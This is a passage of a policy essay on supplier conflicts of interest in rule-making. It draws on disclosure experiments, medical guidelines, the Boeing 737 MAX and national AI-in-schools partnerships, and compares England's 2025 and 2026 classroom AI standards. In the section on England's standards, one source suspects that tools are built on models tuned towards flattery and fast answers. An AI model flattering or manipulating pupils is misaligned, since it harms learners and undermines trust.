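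Disclosure can also change which conflicts of interest people accept. In later experiments, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict, and found that those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. This is probably the best argument for disclosure rules. It applies to outside consultants and academics who could refuse a supplier's money, but not to the supplier, which cannot give up its interest in its own product.

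### The pressure to say yes

In the coin and house experiments, advisers and guessers communicated on paper. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain studied what happens when refusing advice is socially awkward. They offered people a choice of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A was worth more than twice as much as die B on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Conflicted advisers got a roll of their own only if the person they advised picked die B.

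Among people whose adviser recommended the worse die, 52% followed the advice when they didn't know about the adviser's conflict of interest, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. Those told of the conflict reported trusting the advice less and liking their choice less, but also feeling more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about saying no. Loewenstein and colleagues explain that, after the disclosure, turning down the advice implied that the adviser was corrupt.

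The effect shrank when someone other than the adviser privately told people about the conflict of interest. It also shrank when people chose out of the adviser's sight or had time to think. A government could easily take similar precautions. For example, an official could hear the supplier's case in one meeting and settle the wording in another, without the supplier's staff present.

A second opinion helped too, but only under demanding conditions. Cain and colleagues found that people who heard from one conflicted adviser took the advice nearly at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. People who also heard from an unconflicted adviser gave the conflicted advice less weight. This worked only when the two opinions arrived together, each was labeled to show whether its author had a conflict, and the conflicted advice was visibly biased. If an independent evaluator reports six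 months after the supplier's draft, the official has probably already settled on something close to the draft.

### Conflicts of interest in medical guidelines

Laboratory studies can isolate a cause, but their participants have only a few dollars at stake. Studies of medicine examine real decisions, though with much less certainty about what caused them. Clinical guidelines closely resemble usage rules because they tell doctors which treatments to use and for whom. Doctors usually write these guidelines, and companies that make the treatments may pay those doctors for research, lectures or consulting.

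The main review of this evidence is *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, which Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2020. They gathered 21 studies that compared documents by authors with and without conflicts of interest. The studies covered clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews (expert summaries of a field written without a fixed method).

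For all four kinds of document together, the relative risk was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 documents without financial conflicts favoured a drug or device, 63 of every 100 with conflicts would. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The estimate for guidelines alone was also 1.26, but the interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so conflicts might make a favourable recommendation anywhere from 7% less likely to 69% more likely. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a 2023 guide for guideline readers, still relied on this figure and called the extent of the influence uncertain.

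These studies were observational and did not assign conflicts of interest to doctors at random. A company may prefer to hire experts who already admire its drug. A very good drug may also attract both favourable guidelines and many researchers who have worked with its maker. In either case, conflicts and favourable recommendations would occur together even if the money did not influence anyone. Nejstgaard and colleagues stress this risk.

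Undisclosed conflicts could also cause an error in the other direction. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports that a 2019 review found that 32% of guideline authors had financial conflicts they had not disclosed. If researchers counted some of those authors as free of conflicts, the two groups in the comparison were more alike than they seemed, and the measured difference is too small. It is hard to say which error is larger.

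Authors can also have a financial stake in a guideline without taking money from a company. Radiologists, for example, carry out breast cancer screening and would gain from more of it. One study in the BMJ review looked at 12 guidelines on this screening and found that those with radiologists among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend it routinely. This is weak evidence, because the confidence interval is wide (0.92 to 4.77).

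Medical organisations have responded with policies but have often failed to follow them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a 2016 study, compared organisations' stated policies with the guidelines they published. Of the 41 organisations that reported requiring most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts, 25 had produced at least one guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies. Organisations complied better with bans on direct industry funding, with only 3 breaches among 47 organisations. A ban on funding is simpler to apply than a limit on committee members' ties, especially in a specialty where most experts have worked with industry.

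The medical evidence makes a moderate bias likely and a huge one unlikely, at least on average. Governments that co-write AI rules should be careful about assuming the same for their own rules, because the company's own employees may write them, whereas in most medical guidelines the company pays some of the people who do the writing.

### How the 737 MAX came to need no simulator training

Averages also hide the rare cases when a rule goes badly wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best documented example, largely because of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records.

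The MAX was a new version of the 737, an aircraft that thousands of pilots already flew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide what extra training those pilots needed before flying the MAX. Its Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle makes this decision after test flights. Under "Level B", pilots take lessons on a computer. A higher level can require sessions in a flight simulator, which are expensive and slow to arrange. American Airlines had one MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots of the 737.

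Boeing wanted Level B from the start. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the old and new versions. It also agreed to cover certain training costs if the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training. The committee estimated Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million, a figure that appears to include 115 planes Southwest had only an option to buy. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced in a press release that pilots would not need a simulator course.

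The MAX carried new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot, and it relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this finding. In June 2013, Boeing employees noted after a meeting that stressing that MCAS was new could lead to more demanding certification and training.

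The FAA's Seattle group was willing to challenge Boeing. In May 2015 its manager wrote that Boeing's plan for computer training would probably be insufficient, and named six systems that might require more. He also noted that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training because training costs their customers money. MCAS was not on his list because Boeing had presented it as an addition to an existing system and the early version did not look alarming.

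On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let the MCAS software act at lower speeds and gave it much more control over the plane. A few hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He told an official that the software operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed, and in August it set pilot training at Level B. It later estimated that pilots could finish the course in about two hours. Boeing gave Forkner's team an award for its part in this.

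Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The plane had the same fault the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches to use. On 10 March 2019, another bad sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

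The training decision was only one of several causes. Boeing had designed MCAS to depend on a single sensor, and a Florida repair shop had sent Lion Air a sensor that was off by 21 degrees. Simulator sessions would have helped only if they had included an MCAS failure, and the Seattle group had little reason to ask for one because it didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Boeing's managers told investigators that they had been aiming for safety, since a pilot who flies both versions in one day is better off if they behave alike. This argument has some merit, but it holds only if the planes do behave alike, including when something fails.

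The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, and what it called regulatory capture at the FAA. The Justice Department focused on the training decision. In January 2021 it charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer prosecution for more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Seattle group about MCAS. Prosecutors then charged one of the pilots, Forkner, with fraud, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

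The acquittal shows only that prosecutors failed to prove Forkner's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not that the rule was sound. The committee's staff had been unable to establish whether anyone told him about the redesign before he wrote to the FAA. Two senior managers thought he should have known but weren't sure he did. A regulator can receive a false account of a product from someone who believes it. In the advice model, the supplier is a single mind that knows the truth, but in a company of Boeing's size, one department may have the test result while the negotiator works in another, and a bonus or an award may depend on the negotiation.

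The case also shows that knowing a supplier is biased can help very little. The Seattle manager had described Boeing's motive accurately in writing, and the FAA had full power to require simulators. But the FAA did not know about the 2012 test result or the redesign. Requiring Boeing to tell the FAA about every later change to MCAS would have helped more than any declaration of interest. AI suppliers change their software far more often than Boeing changes its planes, so rules for AI products probably need such a requirement even more.

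Boeing also did not reliably correct its own documents. In August 2017 it found that the cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. It put off the repair until 2020 and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. Boeing and the FAA both held that the alert was not critical to safety, and they may have been right. But a year after the discovery, Lion Air was relying on a Boeing manual that still described the alert as working.

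### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Aviation also has a well-regarded example of government and industry working together on safety, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. US agencies and aviation companies set it up in the late 1990s to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents in the United States by 80% in ten years. Its members include the FAA, NASA, Boeing, Airbus, airlines, and unions representing pilots and air traffic controllers. According to the FAA, the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

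The team's analysts first sorted records of past accidents by type, such as planes flown into the ground while under full control, and worked out which changes in equipment, training or procedure would have prevented the most deaths. Members then agreed on a list of changes and adopted it, mostly voluntarily. Later the team could also draw on flight data and crew reports that airlines pool in a shared system. A non-profit organisation runs the system and removes the names of the airlines and crews.

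The team should not get credit for the whole 83% fall. Airlines were replacing old planes with safer ones during the same years, and the FAA required some of the most useful equipment, such as systems that warn of approaching terrain. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened without the team, and the FAA is a member of the team it praises. Even so, a fall of that size makes it hard to argue that regulators should never work closely with the companies they oversee.

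Boeing took part in both arrangements, so a difference in corporate character can't explain why one went so much better. What the company stood to lose is a more likely explanation. The safety team's recommendations applied to many manufacturers and airlines at once, and a crash involving any one of them frightens the others' passengers too. No single recommendation decided whether one product would sell, but Boeing's contract with Southwest gave it a financial stake in the FAA reaching one particular decision.

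The safety team could also check a manufacturer's account of a hazard against accident reports and, later, airline data that the manufacturer did not control. Pilots' unions had their members' lives at stake and little reason to save a manufacturer money. In theory, a second expert is useful because of roughly this kind of opposed interest. By contrast, when the FAA set the training level for the MAX, nearly everything it knew about MCAS came from Boeing.

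A group of AI suppliers, schools and teachers' unions could copy parts of this, for instance by pooling reports of harmful chatbot answers across products. Hospitals could do the same with prescribing errors. These reports would make it easier to revise rules that are too lenient, without relying on one supplier's candour. Suppliers might resist if the reports named their products, but removing the names would make it harder for a school to choose between products.

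Pooled data also come from flights that have already taken place, so they could not have revealed the danger of MCAS before the MAX carried passengers. The safety team had existed for about twenty years when Lion Air flight 610 took off, and Boeing was a member. But only Boeing had the record of the 2012 simulator test, the one record that might have changed the training decision in 2016.

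## School partnerships: what the published agreements say about who sets the rules

Governments including Estonia's and El Salvador's have agreed with AI companies to bring chatbots into their schools. Three kinds of document offer evidence of who sets the rules in these partnerships. Announcements are the easiest to find, but companies write them partly to win customers, and ministers often want to appear ambitious. Signed agreements are better evidence because both sides had to accept the wording. Administrative records, such as enrolment figures, training plans and survey results, are the best guide to what officials did after signing.

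Most of the public evidence on schools comes from announcements, and there is less of it than there seems to be. Greek News Agenda, a Greek government news site, used whole sentences from OpenAI's announcement to report Greece's agreement with the company, so the two pages are one source.

### Two accounts of Iceland's pilot

On 4 November, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a partnership with Iceland's education ministry (Anthropic, 2025). It called the project "one of the world's first comprehensive national AI education pilots" and promised hundreds of teachers access to Claude, training materials and a support network. The announcement did not give the pilot's length, name an evaluator, or mention the teachers' union or Google, whose product more than half of the participating teachers were going to use. A day later, *Anthropic to bring its AI to hundreds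 of teachers in Iceland* (Min, 2025) reported that the government had not disclosed the pilot's length or cost.

*Iceland's AI Pilot in Education* describes a smaller and more tentative project, a six-month pilot from October 2025 to April 2026 with about 7% of the country's primary and secondary teachers. ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, wrote it to correct coverage it considered misleading, drawing on Iceland's Directorate of Education and School Services and the Icelandic Teachers' Union. Around 300 teachers in primary and lower secondary schools would get Google's Gemini, and about 260 in upper secondary and vocational schools would get Claude. Teachers volunteered, could use the tools as much or as little as they liked, and only had to fill in a short survey every few weeks. The directorate stressed that this was "only a pilot project", meant to assess the effects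 before anyone decided whether and how schools should use such tools.

ETUCE has an interest in the matter, since it campaigns against commercial influence on education. But its figures are consistent, because 300 teachers (5% of one group) and 260 teachers (14% of the other) come to about 7% of the two groups combined. The Directorate of Education and School Services' *AI Pilot Project* page also confirms that the directorate leads the project, the union collaborates, and both companies supply tools.

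Anthropic's announcement is consistent with these facts. About 260 teachers is "hundreds", and a pilot can reach every region of a country and still be small. But a reader could easily conclude that Iceland had chosen Claude for its schools, when it was trying two products and had committed to neither. Google's *Transforming Nordic classrooms through responsible AI partnerships* has the same gap. It describes a pilot with 300 teachers and the education ministry but doesn't mention Anthropic or the union.

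### Who does what in Iceland

The directorate runs the pilot and gives teachers access. Teachers learn through course materials and a support network, and practising teachers lead groups where participants share their experiences. The chair of the upper secondary teachers' association, quoted by ETUCE, says these leaders had no earlier connection with Anthropic or the directorate and now pass questions between both organisations and the teachers. Many of the questions concern ethics, teaching methods and data privacy.

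The union's role is less clear. ETUCE first called the union's involvement "pivotal" and credited it with helping during the design phase and recruiting participants. A later account from the Icelandic union, ETUCE's *Preparing Teachers for the Age of AI*, calls the union an "advisory member". This suggests much less power, since an adviser can raise objections but presumably cannot block a decision.

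No public document identifies who wrote the classroom rules that applied during the pilot. Such rules would have had to settle questions such as what teachers could upload, since Anthropic wrote that Claude would learn from each teacher's methods and materials. Without national rules, teachers probably relied on data-protection law, their own schools' policies and each supplier's acceptable use policy.

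National rules are supposed to come later. According to the Icelandic union, a key objective of the pilot is to support a national framework for AI in education, with the participating teachers contributing to it. The union's account describes no role for the suppliers in writing the framework. If Iceland keeps to this plan, officials will write the rules after watching several hundred teachers use two products, so they will depend less on what the suppliers tell them.

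### The missing Icelandic results

The pilot was due to end in April 2026, but no public evaluation seems to exist yet. The union reports initial outcomes, including more confident teachers, closer collaboration between schools and a better understanding of ethical problems, but gives no figures. It also mentions preliminary results due in October 2026, but these appear to come from separate talks with public employers about the value of teachers' work.

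In October a government-appointed group published 69 proposals on AI in ten policy areas, according to All Things Nordic's *Iceland’s AI Plan Puts Language and Public Services at the Centre* (2026). Some of the proposals concern schools, Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government* (2026) reports. Teachers and parents can't check them against the survey data from the pilot because the data haven't been published.

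A change of minister may have slowed things down. Guðmundur Ingi Kristinsson, who was education minister when the pilot began, said he looked forward to "seeing the results and discussing the next steps". According to the Government of Iceland, his successor took office on 11 January 2026, about halfway through the pilot. The pilot may also have continued past April. *Er Ísland að undirbúa nemendur fyrir framtíðina?* (Birgisdóttir, 2026), a July opinion piece on whether Iceland is preparing its students for the future, still described it in the present tense, though that is thin evidence. If teachers keep their access while the results stay unpublished, the trial will gradually turn into adoption without anyone having decided on it.

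Publication would be of limited help. The teachers volunteered, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and the surveys could measure teachers' opinions but not what pupils learned. The surveys also could not fairly compare the two products, because teachers of younger pupils got Gemini and teachers of older pupils got Claude. Using two suppliers still helps Iceland, because if one asks for terms the directorate dislikes, some teachers already know how to use the other's product.

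### Greece

OpenAI agreed to share best practices for teacher training in Greece, and whether that counts as co-writing rules depends on how trainers use them. The practices are advice if trainers present them as optional. But if the training slides use them to tell every participating teacher what is allowed, OpenAI has in effect written usage rules, even though no official adopted them.

The Onassis Foundation, a Greek philanthropic institution, describes how work is divided in the pilot, which covers 20 high schools. An organisation called The Tipping Point in Education oversees the training, under the guidance of the education ministry and the Institute of Educational Policy. The ministry also has administrative controls over ChatGPT Edu. So OpenAI's advice reaches teachers through Greek bodies, which could rewrite it.

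A joint task force oversees the pilot. OpenAI names representatives of the prime minister's office, the education ministry and the Onassis Foundation as members. It does not name itself, although the list may be incomplete. Excluding the supplier is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the task force independent. Although the foundation has no chatbot to sell, it would be judging its own work, because it pays for the programme and leads its implementation. Six of the 20 schools also belong to the network of Onassis public schools.

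OpenAI expects the programme to spread across the Greek school system "following successful outcomes", but does not define success or say who will measure it. The prime minister and the president of the foundation signed or publicly championed the agreement, so their representatives will find it awkward to report that the programme failed.

The signed memorandum could answer some of these questions, but outsiders have had trouble getting it. In September 2025 Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, asked the ministry for the memorandum and for related documents that it believed two Greek laws required. Homo Digitalis said the ministry had not replied by 30 March 2026. The group also joined an open letter from 22 organisations and experts, who asked how the ministry had chosen the schools, what data the programme collects and whether anyone had considered open-source alternatives. Teachers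 had begun training in October and using the tools in December, and the student phase was scheduled for March to June, so the letter arrived when students were due to start using the product.

*Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom?*, a critique by the AI policy researcher Fotopoulou, describes the memorandum as not legally binding and says that teachers, parents and students were largely absent from the consultation. But it also reports that schools will not use AI to assess students, a clear limit that came from the Greek state. A government advisory committee had formed two years earlier to produce an ethical framework for AI in education, so Greece may have had more material of its own to draw on than the partnership's announcements suggest.

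### Estonia

Estonia began earlier and on a larger scale. In February, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu to the country's secondary schools, starting with 10th and 11th graders by September. It would also provide technical support and help with custom versions of the chatbot for tasks such as lesson planning and feedback. ChatGPT Edu was to be part of AI Leap, a national programme launched by the Estonian president, which would supply free AI tools and "a framework for their use in learning".

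OpenAI appears to provide the chatbot and AI Leap the rules, but knowing which organisation issued the framework does not rule out co-writing. AI Leap is a collaboration between the public and private sectors, and OpenAI's announcement does not name the people who would write the framework. A published list of authors would show whether OpenAI took part.

The Estonian partnership includes a named research project, which the Greek announcements lack. OpenAI, AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying how AI affects learning among more than 20,000 students over time. OpenAI has committed to sharing the findings publicly. The study is a much better check than a satisfaction survey run by the supplier, because it involves two universities with reputations to protect.

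Still, the supplier is one of the partners in the study, so the evaluation is not quite independent. How much that matters depends on details that OpenAI has not announced, such as who chose the measures of learning, who holds the data, and whether the universities can publish without the company's approval. The study's size may also be a problem. By May 2026 ChatGPT Edu had reached a little over 20,000 Estonian students, and the study probably includes nearly all of them. Unless the researchers can find similar students without access, they will struggle to separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

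| | Iceland | Greece | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier provides | Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google | ChatGPT Edu, technical support, advice on safe use | ChatGPT Edu, technical support, help with custom chatbots |
| Who trains teachers | The directorate's programme, with teachers leading groups | The Tipping Point, using training that OpenAI helps design | AI Leap, with support from OpenAI |
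| Who writes classroom rules | No author named for the pilot; a national framework is to follow | No author named; the state has ruled out use in assessment | AI Leap supplies a framework; no authors named |
| Who oversees | The directorate, with the union as adviser | Prime minister's office, ministry and Onassis Foundation | The education ministry, through AI Leap |
| Who measures results | Regular teacher surveys; no evaluator named | No one named | OpenAI, AI Leap and two universities |

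The row on classroom rules has the fewest entries. Governments and suppliers announce who will provide the software and who will train the teachers, because both are benefits. They seem to treat the rules as a detail for later, although the rules determine what happens in a lesson.

### OpenAI's template for other countries

In January, OpenAI (2026) turned these one-off deals into a programme called Education for Countries. Its four standard elements are AI tools, research on learning outcomes, training and certification, and a network where governments and researchers share what they have learned. The first members were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and the association of Italian university rectors.

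A template lets a ministry with few specialists copy what worked in Estonia and avoid what went wrong there. OpenAI also recommends starting cautiously, with tools and training for teachers first and small pilots for high-school students later. But none of the template's four elements specifies who should write classroom rules, and every country that adopts the template will have the same gap.

The programme's stated purpose also differs from a ministry's. OpenAI says it aims to close the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI tools can do and what people do with them. To close that gap, people would have to use AI more, or at least more ambitiously. A ministry wants children to learn, and the two aims coincide only where using AI more helps them learn.

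OpenAI (2026) said in a May update that deployments now begin as research partnerships using its own Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which gives the supplier a larger role in measuring results. Common measures make it easier to compare countries, and a small ministry might otherwise measure nothing. But the supplier then provides the product, helps train the people who use it, and provides the means of judging it. A government could reduce this dependence cheaply by adding its own examinations to the measures.

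The early results in the same update mostly concern use and opinion. In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators completed training, and 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. Nine in ten of the educators surveyed there found ChatGPT Edu useful for work. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators in a university survey reported higher productivity, and they estimated that it saved them around five hours a week. These figures are good evidence that teachers like the product, but they don't measure whether students learned more.

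OpenAI reports that a team at Slovakia's education ministry used its Workspace Agents to draft revised professional standards for teachers, linked to the national AI competency framework, and that this cut months of work to hours. Officials presumably edited the text, and an AI system may well draft such standards competently, but people find it hard to move away from a first draft. Where the standards cover teachers' use of AI, OpenAI's product has drafted rules that could affect OpenAI's sales, without any of the company's employees having to take part. Few conflict-of-interest policies would cover this, because they apply to people. The ministry could publish the draft alongside the final version to show how much its staff changed.

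Singapore, which joined in May, appears to be in a stronger position. According to the same update, its education ministry has been exploring tools from several companies, and OpenAI is supporting uses that the ministry and the government's technology agency have developed. A government with its own engineers can ask a supplier for help with a particular task, so it has less need for the supplier's full package.

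### El Salvador and Rwanda

The most openly declared case of co-writing AI rules for schools is in El Salvador. In December 2025, the Salvadoran government and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, announced that they would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. They also said they would jointly develop frameworks for the responsible use of AI in classrooms. This disclosure is useful because anyone reading a future Salvadoran framework will know that the supplier helped write it. But it is worrying that the partners settled the scale of the rollout before writing the rules. If they found Grok unsuitable for younger children while writing the framework, that finding would contradict a commitment both had already made. No finished framework appears to be public.

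Anthropic's work in Rwanda started in November 2025 with a plan to train up to 2,000 teachers, along with some civil servants, and to introduce a learning companion built on Claude. A memorandum of understanding from February 2026 also covers health and other public services. The announced terms mainly concern access and training. As in Iceland, they do not specify who will set the rules for how teachers may use the product.

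### Ready-made guidance in the United States

In the United States, suppliers can influence school rules without an agreement with any government. Constantin (2026), in *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear*, reports from Stanford's AI Index that half of US schools have no AI policy. A principal at a school without one can save weeks of work by adapting guidance someone else has written.

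Code.org, the Educational Testing Service, the World Economic Forum and other organisations launched TeachAI in May 2023 to offer schools and state education departments guidance on AI. Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, according to *Education and Tech Heavy Hitters Launch AI Learning Initiative* (Klein and Langreo, 2023). So did the national associations of state school chiefs, state boards of education and school superintendents, whose members issue or carry out such guidance. Taking part gave the companies a way to influence a text that thousands of school districts might copy, at a time when most districts had no guidance, though it does not prove that company staff wrote any of the text.

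TeachAI's *Sample Guidance* forbids using AI to monitor teachers, says that AI will not be solely responsible for grading, and requires people to review AI output before they use it. It lists nine kinds of prohibited use or risk and twelve examples of responsible use. It also invites districts to insert their own policies and describes itself as illustrative.

Some of its provisions protect students and also benefit suppliers. One tells teachers not to use software that claims to detect AI-written work, because its accuracy is questionable. That is a good reason, since a false accusation can seriously harm a student, but the makers of chatbots also benefit when students are less afraid of being caught using them. Another provision bars staff and students from entering personal data into tools without an approved privacy agreement. This is also sound advice, and it steers schools away from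 free chatbots and towards the education versions that companies sell. A supplier's interest in such rules is a reason to ask for the evidence behind them, but not to reject them.

The order of the principles favors adoption. The first commits the school to using AI to help all its students achieve their goals, and only the fourth mentions evaluating "if and when to use AI tools". A district that adopts the text unchanged therefore commits to using AI before it considers whether to use it. The further reading on buying AI includes principles from a trade association for education technology companies, alongside ratings from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families. Having several suppliers in the coalition wouldn't correct this bias, because they all gain when schools use more AI. The educators' associations could correct it, but they joined an initiative whose purpose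 was to help schools adopt AI well.

It is hard to say how far TeachAI's wording has spread. By January 2025, TeachAI counted 26 states, plus Puerto Rico, that had published AI guidance, but the count includes all such guidance, whether or not it drew on TeachAI. Researchers could measure the reuse fairly easily by searching state documents for the more distinctive sentences in TeachAI's sample. They would also have to check the dates, since TeachAI borrowed from others, including the US Department of Education, and two similar texts may share an older source.

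### Whether suppliers made the rules worse

Documents like these show much of how roles are divided. For instance, Iceland's directorate runs its pilot, and the foundation that pays for the Greek pilot also helps oversee it. It is much harder to tell whether a supplier's involvement made the rules worse. Most of these countries have no published classroom rules to judge, and where a text does exist, as with TeachAI, nobody knows what it would have contained without the companies' involvement.

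Successive drafts would help show what changed after a supplier joined in. England has published more than one version of its product standards, but none of the national school partnerships seems to have released drafts of its classroom rules. Readers could also compare countries if Iceland's teachers produce a national framework and El Salvador publishes the one it is writing with xAI. They could look for questions that only one framework addresses, such as a minimum age or parents' right to refuse. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison could only suggest where to look further.

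Evidence about students would be the most valuable, but governments have often accepted weaker evidence. When Northern Ireland's Education Authority announced its rollout of Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, it cited a single, supplier-funded study of Copilot. Slugger O'Toole's *AI in NI schools* (2026) objects that the study recorded what participants believed and did not measure what pupils learned.

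Better studies are possible. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review updated in November, counts 52 papers that use randomised trials or similar methods to estimate the effects of generative AI in education, up from 20 in March. The review warns against applying the findings broadly across American schools, where only five of the new studies of student-facing tools took place.

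Even a good trial of a chatbot would not show whether its rules were good. If students learned less, the product might be at fault, the rules might be too loose, or teachers might have ignored sensible rules. To test the rules, a ministry could give the same product to two randomly chosen groups of schools. One group would follow the practices the supplier recommends, and the other would follow rules written by teachers without the supplier's help. A trial in Greece's 20 schools could detect only a large difference. Kazakhstan, with a deployment in all 20 of its regions, could probably run such a trial if enough schools took part.

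## Two rulebooks compared draft by draft: English classrooms and US federal contracts

Two rulebooks have a fuller public record than the national school partnerships do. England's Department for Education has published two versions of its safety rules for classroom AI, and GSA, the US federal purchasing agency, has published two drafts and a final text of a contract clause on AI. Both cases include some record of whom officials heard from between versions.

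### How to read a change between drafts

When a clause disappears after a company objects to it, the objection may be the cause, but officials may also have noticed the problem themselves or had to comply with a new law. A match between a request and a change is most convincing as evidence of the company's influence when the request was specific and nobody else made it. A company that asks for "more clarity" can nearly always find something clearer in the next version. If a company proposes an unusual three-part test and the next version contains the same three parts, coincidence is unlikely.

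Refused requests matter as much as granted ones. If an industry group makes ten requests and gets four, a reader who looks only at the changes will find four that match the group's requests and may conclude that the group wrote the rules.

Comparing published versions can't reveal whether a company influenced the first one. If a company persuades officials to leave a subject out before publication, there is no earlier text to compare. A change a supplier asked for may still be an improvement, since suppliers often know which duties are unworkable.

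### England's first version

The Department for Education published its "product safety expectations" on 22 January 2025. Its press release that day, *Education Secretary outlines plans to modernise education sector* (2025), named Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Amazon Web Services as "amongst the firms" that had helped develop them. Avallain, an education technology company, was invited to take part in consultations, according to Vidal's *UK's Generative AI* (2025). Teachmate (2025) reported that it had helped review the text and that its chief executive had joined two ministers to endorse it. The company judged the expectations proportionate and thought they would not stifle useful products.

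The Department for Education organised the 2025 text under seven headings: filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, intellectual property, design and testing, and governance. Most of these would also concern a bank buying office software, and none of the duties covered how a chatbot should teach or talk to a child. The department also wrote that its expectations "do not prescribe specific approaches" for reaching the outcomes it wanted.

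There is a good case for rules of this kind, because a supplier may find a better way to reach a goal than officials would. Such rules also leave most of the product's design to the supplier. But a department that had never met a technology company could have chosen the same seven headings, since existing law on child protection, data and copyright already deals with much of what they cover. Outsiders would need a draft from before the companies became involved to tell whether they influenced the choice, and the department does not seem to have published one.

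### What the department changed a year later

On 19 January 2026 the Department for Education renamed the expectations "standards" and increased the number of headings from seven to 13. It also deleted the sentence about not prescribing approaches.

| Heading | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose; educational use cases | No sections | Suppliers state what the product is for and back their claims with evidence |
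| Filtering | Built in, or a separate filter on top | Built in |
| Monitoring and reporting | Log prompts and responses; alert staff to harmful content | The same, plus a named child-protection contact and reports on how each pupil uses the tool |
| Security | Seven duties, such as resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | The same seven duties |
| Privacy and data protection | No commercial use of personal data without a lawful basis | Nearly the same |
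| Intellectual property | No commercial use of inputs or outputs without the copyright owner's permission | Covers inputs only; clearer duty to get a parent's permission |
| Design and testing | Test with realistic users and before each new release | The same |
| Governance | Risk assessment and a complaints procedure | Nearly the same |
| Cognitive development | No section | Hints before answers; reports on pupils who let the tool do their thinking |
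| Emotional and social development | No section | No human-like persona; time limits |
| Mental health | No section | Detect distress and direct the pupil to a person |
| Manipulation | No section | No flattery, social pressure or steering towards paid options |

The sections on cognitive and emotional development would constrain a chatbot's design the most. A general-purpose chatbot usually answers the question directly, but under the standards a product for pupils starts with a hint, asks the pupil to attempt a first step, and shows a full solution only "after a genuine learner attempt". Switching from coaching to a mode that gives answers freely should take extra effort or require a teacher's approval. The product should also detect when pupils are not doing the work themselves, such as when they paste text into the answer box or accept an auto-complete suggestion that fills most of it.

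Under the section on emotional development, products should avoid "I-statements", such as "I think", and names or avatars that suggest a person. Short role-play exercises, such as language practice, are exempt. On a strict reading, even the name Claude might not comply. When a pupil reaches a hard time limit, the product should end the session and stay locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. It may keep what a pupil typed only where this supports learning or monitoring.

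To meet these duties, a company that sells one chatbot to everyone would need to build a separate version for schools, because adding a filter would not be enough. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspects that many tools in schools do not yet comply, because companies build them on models tuned towards flattery and fast answers. Other new duties require little change to the product. For example, suppliers should train their technical teams in child safety and publish a protocol for mental health crises.

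The department also loosened a rule. Suppliers no longer need the copyright owner's permission to use a chatbot's outputs commercially, for example to train or improve a model. The department may have had a legal reason, since it is often unclear who owns the copyright in AI-generated text, if anyone does. Its change notes don't mention the subject.

A stricter rule can also help some suppliers. In 2025 a company could meet the filtering duty by putting a separate filter on top of an AI product. Under the 2026 text, the filter should be built into the product, so schools don't have to assemble a safe system themselves. This helps large suppliers that have their own filters but hurts companies that sell filters separately. The design and testing section still allows for "a separate safety layer", so the department may not have meant to exclude those companies.

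### Why the English text changed

The record only partly supports the conclusion that companies kept the first version narrow and pupils then widened it.

Davies writes that many of the updates reflect what pupils said in 2025, in discussions that Davies's employer, Connected by Data, held with more than 1,000 of them. For example, pupils raised the idea of a "schools mode", which resembles the duty to give hints before answers. Connected by Data has an interest in showing that its discussions mattered, but the resemblance is fairly specific.

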